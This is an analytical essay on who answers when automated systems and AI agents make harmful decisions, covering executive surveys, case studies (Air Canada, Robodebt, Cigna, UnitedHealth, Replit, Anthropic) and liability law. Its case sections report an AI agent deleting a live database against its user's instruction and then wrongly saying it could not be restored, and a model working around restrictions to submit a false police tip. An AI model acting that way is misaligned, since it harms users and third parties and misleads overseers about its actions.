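In spring 2025, the management journal MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG surveyed executives around the world and received 2,102 responses. According to their report, *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, 35% of organisations had adopted agentic AI and another 44% planned to do so soon. The report warns that the technology is spreading faster than leaders can assign the right to make decisions.

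BCG reports that only 10% of organisations said they had given AI decision-making powers, although respondents expected this to reach 35% within three years. Even if all of the 10% were using agents, they would make up less than a third of the organisations that had adopted agents.

The 10% figure probably understates how many decisions AI was making in practice. A lender whose officers sign every refusal without reading the file could honestly answer that it had delegated nothing. If Elsayed and Jones's interviewees are right about unmonitored agents, executives may also not know what their employees' agents do. The survey is more than a year and a half old, and agents have become much more capable since, so the current figure could be considerably higher.

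According to Fortune (2026), 76% of executives in the 2025 study thought of agentic AI more as a co-worker than as a tool. Describing AI this way may affect how people behave. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 1,200 managers. When the AI was described as an employee, the managers found 18% fewer errors, individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the AI's share rose by 8. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague and found that people blame an employee more when a teammate is an AI. The two findings seem to conflict, but Kropp and colleagues compared two ways of describing the AI.

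These surveys can show what executives and managers believe about their organisations, but not whether an employee who has to explain a refusal, or the customer who receives it, would agree.

### A panel of experts

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 29 responded. Of these, 55% agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 10% were neutral, and 17% (five people) disagreed or strongly disagreed.

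Most of the majority's quoted comments are about describing AI agents as autonomous. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned, much as Medsker and Virmani do, that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for companies and governments to escape responsibility. Amit Shah, chief executive of Instalily.ai, called the idea of an autonomous decision maker "a governance fiction". The article also advised companies to name a person accountable for every decision.

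Tshilidzi Marwala, of the United Nations University, strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that governance doesn't necessarily fail when it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Katia Walsh, of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, would not treat them that way when the stakes are high, but thought it "may be just fine" in other contexts.

The 72% is hard to interpret because the statement is ambiguous. It could mean that agents should not count as responsible for what they do, or that companies should not let them make decisions alone. Chesterman and Shah object to holding agents responsible, but someone could agree with them and still let an agent approve refunds. Walsh addresses which decisions an agent should make. The vote is therefore good evidence that most of these experts reject blaming the agent, but it doesn't show how many would require a person to approve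 each loan refusal.

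## Case reports of who answered when an automated decision went wrong

Most of the experts on that panel rejected blaming an AI agent for what it does. What organisations do after a real failure is a better test of whether they agree, because by then somebody has a reason to avoid the blame. Documents or public statements establish at least some of the basic facts of each case below: who or what decided, who could have stopped it, what record existed, and who paid or faced a sanction. Only the last two cases involve AI agents. The others involve simpler software, which ought to be easier to answer for.

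### The airline chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt paid full price to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for a partial refund. The airline refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page containing that policy.

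In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, a paraphrase that people often mistake for the airline's own claim. Taken literally, the airline's argument would also have excused it for mistakes by its human staff, so the case is weaker evidence of a company hiding behind AI than people usually suppose.

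Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt the wrong advice, but people at the airline refused the refund. In February 2023, an employee who had seen Moffatt's screenshot admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada could have ended the dispute then by paying a few hundred dollars, but it offered a $200 coupon instead.

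Moffatt won because of the screenshot of the chatbot's advice. Moffatt had also spoken to an airline employee by phone on the day of the first booking, but there was no evidence of whether the employee had mentioned applying later. If the employee, rather than the chatbot, had given the wrong advice, Moffatt would have had much more trouble proving it. This supports Masley's claim that computers can be easier to hold accountable than people.

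In February 2024, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so nobody learned why the answer was wrong or who was supposed to check it. Moffatt received compensation but no explanation. Nissenbaum wanted to keep liability and accountability distinct because of cases like this. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards the ruling as a small step from earlier cases, which held people liable for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

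### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was far larger. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed the plan and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. It was meant to recover benefits the government had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year.

Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The department compared their reports with tax records, which gave income over a longer period, and spread that income evenly across the fortnights. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and truthfully report no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaging would give A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so this person would seem to have concealed A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The department would then demand repayment of a debt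 that didn't exist.

Unlike the learning machines that worried Matthias, the Robodebt calculation was predictable. Anyone at the department could have worked out what averaging would do to a person with irregular earnings. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. The commission also called the system extremely rigid because the rules stayed in force until somebody changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

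Ministers and senior officials could have changed the rules much sooner. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government continued it until November 2019. During those three years, the scheme's victims mostly answered for its errors, because they had to find old payslips to show that they owed nothing. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports links between the scheme and several suicides.

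The government set up the Robodebt royal commission in August 2022, with a budget of about A$30 million. It held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became government policy, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. She found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", according to the government's statement on the report, Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

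Taxpayers bore the cost when the government cancelled or repaid the debts, settled a class action, and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The commission referred some people for civil or criminal action but put their names in a sealed chapter, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. A separate taskforce later found that 12 public servants had broken their code of conduct. SBS reports that it named only two, the former department heads Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Both had already left the public service, so the findings carried no penalty for them.

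The Robodebt inquiry established who had done what in a large bureaucracy, which shows that investigators can overcome the problem of many hands. But the inquiry needed the power to demand evidence, a large budget and nearly a year. Few customers who suspect that a company's software made an error could trigger a similar inquiry.

### Insurers whose doctors may not have decided

Two American health insurers told customers that medical staff would decide what care to cover. Plaintiffs in two lawsuits, one against each insurer, allege that software made those decisions instead. Both insurers deny it, and no court has yet decided who is right.

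Cigna uses a process called PxDx to reject claims for treatments that don't match preset criteria. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Cigna allege that its doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). They say the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That would come to 100 hours of doctors' time. The figures come from the news organisation ProPublica, which cited documents. Cigna has called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

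If the allegations are true, Cigna's doctors were only formally involved in the decisions. When a doctor signs without reading the file, the rule has made the decision and the signature misleads the patient, even if the rule only checks one code against another and reading the file might add little.

The court's one finding about PxDx favoured Cigna. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient, and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of this. The court therefore accepted that PxDx had not processed those three people's claims, and they lost the right to sue over its use. Even patients who receive a letter may not be able to tell from it that they have grounds to complain. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, received one that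 mentioned PxDx, but says he discovered what Cigna was doing only from ProPublica's article. Cigna had denied his claim in February 2018, more than five years before the lawsuit, and argued that he had sued too late.

Claims against Cigna for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition are going ahead because Cigna's terms require a doctor's review, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to Cigna and the plaintiffs' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask in October to represent a wider class of patients.

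The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care patients will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the health insurance industry.

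In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let two of the seven claims proceed, both based on the insurance contract, and dismissed the others because federal Medicare law overrides them. At that stage the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, including that UnitedHealth promptly issued a new denial whenever patients won an appeal, so that many eventually gave up.

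UnitedHealth says people make its coverage decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The company says nH Predict helps coordinators plan a patient's discharge and choose when to review whether the patient still needs care.

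Even on this account, the tool can influence when a patient's care comes into question. Internal documents may show that it did more. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, a doctor could have signed every denial while the prediction largely determined which patients' cases the doctor reviewed. The coordinators would also have had little freedom to depart from the prediction, like the recruiters in Lee and colleagues' interviews who had to justify disagreeing with a system.

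The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's design, the company's internal AI Review Board, and how it evaluated and disciplined coordinators. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its tool, nH Predict, in 2019. That increase doesn't show whether the additional denials were wrong or whether the tool caused them.

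The judge did not make UnitedHealth disclose the tool's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs may learn what managers intended but can't rerun the tool on a patient's file, which Kleinberg and his co-authors recommend doing to detect discrimination. The judge also postponed the main question of whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, schedules the UnitedHealth case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began. On 1 September, the judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026).

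### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. He had told it to make no further changes without permission.

The agent took this step against its user's instructions, which makes the case closer than the previous ones to what worries philosophers. But Lemkin had stated his ban only in a conversation, and the agent was still technically able to change live data. Replit could have removed that ability by giving the agent a separate copy of the data to work on.

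Lemkin had a record of the conversation and published parts of it. The agent's statements were less reliable than the record of its actions. The agent told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. It also wrote that it had panicked, which doesn't explain why the software ran the command.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He didn't blame the agent or the customer. Lemkin had a large audience, and a less prominent customer might have waited longer for an answer. No court or independent investigator examined the incident, so the public account rests mainly on what the two men chose to post.

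### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Unlike Lemkin, who quickly noticed his missing data, the police had no obvious way to know that an AI model had contacted them. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites during its tests and internal work. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

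Nobody appears to have asked for a false tip. Anthropic could have prevented the tip by testing the model without access to the live internet. After discovering the problem, it suspended that access for all internal evaluations. The company described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. The tip was marked as spam, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives to an innocent person's home.

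About two months passed before Anthropic detected the tip and told the police. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called this delay "unacceptable". Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing a mistake that outsiders might never have traced to it. But it also investigated its own conduct, judged how serious it was and chose the remedy. In Bovens's terms, the police could criticise the company, but they weren't a forum that could make it answer their questions.

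### Late answers, and who held the evidence

| Case | Who or what decided | Who could have stopped it | Main record | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | A chatbot gave the advice; staff refused the refund | Staff who handled the complaint | The customer's screenshot | The airline paid C$812 |
| Robodebt | An averaging formula | Ministers and senior officials | Government files | Public money repaid victims; 12 officials broke their code |
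| Cigna | Disputed | Doctors who signed the denials | Company files and letters | None so far |
| UnitedHealth | Disputed | Doctors and managers | Company files | None so far |
| Replit | An AI agent | Replit | The customer's conversation with the agent | Refund offered; product changed |
| Philadelphia tip | An AI agent | Anthropic | Anthropic's own records | Public criticism; internet access suspended |

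In these cases, accountability was more often delayed than absent. Lemkin waited days and Moffatt waited 15 months, while the commission reported on Robodebt more than six years after the public criticism began. The patients suing the insurers have waited about three years without a finding. The two people who most easily got an answer from an unwilling or embarrassed company both had their own copy of the evidence. In the other cases, the organisation under suspicion held the evidence, and outsiders had to rely on a court, a commission or the organisation's honesty. The size of the claims probably mattered too, since paying Moffatt cost Air Canada very little, whereas losing could cost an insurer a great deal.

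None of these cases clearly shows a moral crumple zone. UnitedHealth's coordinators might be an example if the company did discipline them for departing from the tool's predictions. In Robodebt, the government put the burden on the wrong people in a different way, by making welfare recipients disprove its mistakes.

The cases also give little support to the idea that nobody answers for what agents do. In the two cases where an agent chose the harmful step, the company admitted the problem without a court or commission forcing it to. No company did so in the other cases. That may have more to do with the companies than with agents. Replit and Anthropic both sell AI and depend on customers believing that they can control it. A lender or an insurer that had bought the same agent might have blamed its supplier.

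### Failures that nobody reported

Like the programmers' reports of damaged files, these cases leave out failures that nobody noticed, so they can't show how often automated decisions go wrong or how often anyone answers for them. They probably make accountability look more common than it is. Other travellers may have received the same answer from Air Canada's chatbot and given up when the airline turned them down. But the cases also leave out failures that a company settled with a quick apology, and the many decisions that software got right.

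Potter traces the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" to the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials could have been mostly right or mostly wrong. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the overall error rate, but some patients with strong cases may have been too ill to appeal.

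Potter reports that private Medicare insurers across the industry denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, and that patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. That leaves about 2.8 million denials unchallenged. If only one in ten of those was wrong, 280,000 patients were wrongly denied approval, and most would not appear in any lawsuit or news story.

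Those 3.2 million denials include decisions made with and without algorithms, so they are not evidence that software is worse than people. Doctors and clerks also make mistakes that nobody challenges, and Moffatt's phone call suggests that their mistakes may leave even less of a record. To compare software with people, an independent group of doctors would have to review a random sample of unchallenged denials, some made with algorithms and some without.

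## What statutes and courts say about who is answerable

Philosophers who worry about responsibility gaps ask whether anyone deserves blame for a harm. Courts can often decide who must pay without answering that question, because much of civil law depends on what a company did, sold or controlled, not on what anyone was thinking. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that even legal intent has never simply meant a person's actual state of mind, since courts routinely infer or impute it. They would likewise attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it.

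### Liability without a guilty mind

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a loan officer falsely tells a supplier that the refused firm is insolvent, the lender may have to pay for the damage. This doctrine doesn't fit AI agents well because they are not legal persons and can't commit legal wrongs. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This can help the lender, because someone harmed by an AI agent may have to prove that the lender was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising it. If a careless employee caused the harm, the person would have to prove only the employee's carelessness.

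Agency law determines when one party's acts bind another. A lender whose software mistakenly emails a firm an offer of credit may have to honour it if the firm reasonably believed the offer was genuine. Nearly every US state has a statute under which software can form a contract even if no person knew about it at the time.

To prove negligence, the firm would have to show that the lender owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable lender would, and so caused a foreseeable loss. It would not have to show that anyone at the lender knew about the application. A court might ask whether a reasonable lender would let its agent search the web without checking that the results concerned the right company. *Acting with AI* (2026) identifies five factors that tort law already considers: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from an assigned task. The agent was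 still doing its assigned task of assessing applicants when it searched for news. If it had written to the firm's suppliers, the lender could more plausibly argue that the agent had deviated from that task.

Under product liability, a developer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took care. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. A new EU directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. But it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it wouldn't help a firm that lost business after a mistaken refusal. It also wouldn't cover a company's deleted database, because it excludes data used for professional purposes.

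Directors can also be liable for failing to oversee their company. In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, they are liable only if they made no good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks or knowingly ignored warnings. A lender's board that let agents decide every application and never asked how often the agents were wrong might be at risk. But shareholders would have to prove bad faith, which is difficult. The refused firm couldn't sue on this basis, because the directors owe this duty to the lender.

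The firm's biggest problem is that the refusal may not have been a legal wrong. Lenders generally have no duty to lend, and courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. The firm would have a claim if the lender had refused because of the owner's race or sex, but it might have none if the lender confused it with an insolvent company, whether an AI agent or a loan officer made the mistake. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) rejects the common view that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability law, and in this example, at least, the firm's difficulty has little to do with AI.

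### Rules against blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). Neither the lender nor its supplier could therefore use this defence.

The law was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case in which the defence had succeeded. It cited the Air Canada case as an attempt, but mistakenly presented the tribunal's paraphrase as the airline's own words.

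Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, which leaves room for an argument close to Matthias's. The lender cannot plead that its agent acted autonomously when it searched for news, but it can plead that nobody could have foreseen the mix-up of names. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two arguments, and no published ruling appears to have applied the law yet. As the committee pointed out, plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case.

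*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software supplier can be liable for decisions its customers delegate to it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

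Workday argued that federal discrimination law didn't apply to it because it only sold software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. The relevant statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and the court found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the work of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. The court found nothing in the statutes that distinguished between delegating that work to software and delegating it to a person. Under this reasoning, the legal agent that can be sued is the company, Workday, not its software.

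At the hearing, Judge Rita Lin gave an example that resembles a responsibility gap. Suppose a vendor secretly designs its software to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor intended it. Treating the vendor as the employers' agent closes this gap by bringing the vendor under the law.

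In law, an agent normally acts under somebody's control, but employers can't see how Workday's software reaches its recommendations. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can reconfigure the software, audit its results, overrule it or end the contract. Chang would not extend this liability to a vendor that only supplies a database and doesn't score anyone. That boundary seems sensible, but an AI agent that chooses which records to retrieve could shape a decision without producing a score.

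In 2024, Judge Lin ruled only that Workday could be liable if the allegations were true. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims of discriminatory effects continue. In May 2025, she allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period.

On 22 June 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss newer claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One alleges that the software penalises gaps in employment, which can indicate disability or illness. Workday denies discriminating and says its tools don't make hiring decisions. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends. The two sides were still gathering evidence, according to Mealey's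 *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

The ruling depends on the wording of employment statutes, so it doesn't automatically apply to the developer of a lending agent. It also wouldn't relieve employers of liability. If a lender used the same reasoning to blame its supplier, both companies would probably be defendants.

### What the human has to be able to do

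Other laws require a person to make or review certain decisions. They differ in what they expect of that person:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person must do or be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on an individual | Under regulators' guidance, consider all the relevant data, with the authority and competence to change the decision |
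| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses, such as hiring and assessing an individual's creditworthiness | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Suspending or dismissing someone who works through an app, or closing their account | Make the decision personally |
| California's privacy regulations | Significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
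| California's SB 947 | Disciplining or dismissing an employee | Corroborate the system's output |
| California's and Arizona's health insurance laws | Denying care as medically unnecessary | Assess the individual patient's case as a qualified clinician |

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. A person who is refused a loan under the contract or consent exception can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

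In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which declined to explain in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the lender had decided. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could get no explanation of the score, because the lender couldn't give one and the agency wouldn't have to.

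This is close to Lin's reasoning about Workday. The law can therefore treat a system as decisive even if its supplier and the lender both call it assistive. If officers refuse nearly every firm that an agent marks for refusal, the company that runs the agent may be making the decision. The court didn't say how often a lender has to follow a score before its reliance counts as strong.

The AI Act divides oversight duties between the company that develops a high-risk system and the company that deploys it. Article 14 requires the developer to build the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028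 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, is stricter about dismissals because it requires a person to make the decision, not just review it. It is also one of the few laws that protect employees who oversee automated systems from punishment for doing that job, including for overruling a decision.

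California's privacy regulations, which apply to automated decision-making from January 2027, have the clearest test of human involvement. An officer who signs without reading fails it, as does one who reads everything but can't change the result. If the officer meets all three conditions in the table, the business doesn't have to follow the rules on automated decisions, which include notifying people beforehand and often letting them opt out. A federal banking law exempts much consumer lending from the regulations.

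SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person "corroborate" its output. The employer must then notify the employee and, on request, describe the data it used. Hale (2026), in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, reports that the bill has become law. The corroboration requirement is odd because a reviewer should be looking for errors, and asking someone to corroborate an output invites them to anchor on it.

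The health insurance laws require professional judgement. In California, only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing a batch of denials without opening the files, as the plaintiffs allege Cigna's doctors did, would clearly break a rule like this. But state insurance laws generally don't cover private Medicare plans or employers that fund their own health coverage.

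These laws mostly specify what authority a reviewer must have and what the reviewer must know. None requires reviewers to catch a minimum number of errors, though experiments suggest that informed people with full authority still miss many. A decision with a human reviewer falls outside Article 22 and California's privacy rules, so businesses have an incentive to add a reviewer whose work is just good enough to qualify. This supports Green's objection that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems, although the SCHUFA ruling and California's test both make it riskier to rely on a token reviewer.

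The refused firm could use hardly any of these rights. The GDPR, the AI Act's rule on credit and California's privacy regulations protect individuals, so they might help an owner who borrows in their own name but not one who borrows through a company.

### Moves the other way

Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies can make most significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the three exceptions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still inform people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A British lender could therefore let its agent decide every individual's application and have people review only the decisions that applicants challenge. Reviewers would then spend their time on cases where someone already suspects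 a mistake, but they would miss applicants who don't know they have grounds to complain.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it expected no agreement. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have required courts, in some cases, to presume that a company's proven fault caused the system's harmful output unless the company showed otherwise. The new directive on defective products gives claimants similar help, but only for the kinds of damage it covers. Someone who suffers a purely financial loss from an automated decision has to rely on national law.

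American federal agencies have also pulled back from enforcement against discrimination. Chang recounts that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and that an executive order in April told agencies to give low priority to cases about discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court had already ended deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Workday argued that this undermined earlier rulings in favour of job applicants. Chang replies that the theory of vendor liability still holds because it rests on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent", which no agency can withdraw. But with federal agencies doing less, private plaintiffs have to do more of the work of proving discrimination.

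### Sorting agents like animals

Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, proposes borrowing from the law on dangerous animals. In an interview, Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock sorts agents by how dangerous they are and by whether anyone controls them and can answer for them:

| | Someone is responsible for it | Nobody is |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
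| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

An agent becomes much more dangerous if it has access to money. The lender's agent would start as a Pomeranian but become more like a pit bull if the lender let it pay out loans. The scheme is therefore more useful for classifying what an agent is allowed to do than for classifying AI models.

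Weinstock worries most about AI agents that resemble wolves, which could arise where agents report to one another through so many layers that no one can connect a harm to a person. Other agents may be more like stray dogs, still running long after their owners have forgotten the task. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees feared something similar inside companies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, add that it may be hard to tell which AI caused a harm, because agents can copy themselves, split and merge.

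Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner. A shop could let unidentified agents browse but not buy. Both ideas are practical because the bank and the shop can enforce them without first finding the owner. Weinstock also raises the possibility of giving agents a form of legal personhood so that people could sue them. That would achieve little unless the agent had money or insurance, and it could give the agent's creators a way to avoid paying.

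The historical model is the Charter of the Forest, which Weinstock dates to the 12th century, though Henry III's government issued it in 1217. It regulated the cutting of claws on dogs kept near royal forests, which was done so that they couldn't chase deer, and owners who hadn't done it paid a fine. A modern equivalent would penalise a lender for giving its agent unnecessary powers, even if the agent never misused them.

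The common law also holds people who keep wild animals liable without fault. The Future of Life Institute explains in an article on AI and liability that the owner of a pet wolf must pay for any harm it does, even if it had always been tame. Dog owners have traditionally been liable without fault only if they knew that the dog was dangerous. Applying the wolf rule to powerful agents would spare victims from having to prove carelessness. It would also make a careful lender pay as much as a careless one for the same harm, though the careful one should have to pay less often.

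### Rights that are hard to use

A company can be legally liable for decisions it delegates to AI and still rarely be sued over them. Claims Journal reports that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, yet few people have sued over them. Experts say this is partly because applicants don't know that an employer used AI, and partly because suing over new technology is difficult.

Suppose a lender's mistaken refusal costs a firm $40,000. If one in 50 wrongly refused firms finds out what happened, and one in five of those wins full compensation, the lender can expect to pay $160 per mistake. If carefully reviewing a refusal costs $100 and one refusal in 20 is mistaken, finding each mistake costs at least $2,000. Review would be well worth its cost to the lender and firms combined, but the lender saves money by skipping it. Liability changes the lender's behaviour only if enough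 firms can detect and prove their losses.

Proof has been a serious problem in the Workday case. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, a magistrate judge refused on 29 May 2026 to order Workday to hand over its bias test results. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so the tests were confidential. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm, advise other companies to have lawyers direct their tests for the same reason. Kleinberg and his co-authors argued that software is easier than people to test for discrimination, but that is little use to a plaintiff who can't see the results.

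The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes the refusal almost entirely to Workday's contracts, under which the data belong to the customers. But some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, and the judge encouraged everyone to work out a solution. Companies can create a problem of many hands by contract, even when each keeps good records.

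Automation can also make it easier for people to sue as a group. In 2011, the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together, largely because thousands of local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions separately. When many employers screen applicants with the same software, rejected applicants can challenge that software together. This helped Mobley's case proceed on behalf of others, most of whom could not have afforded to sue alone.

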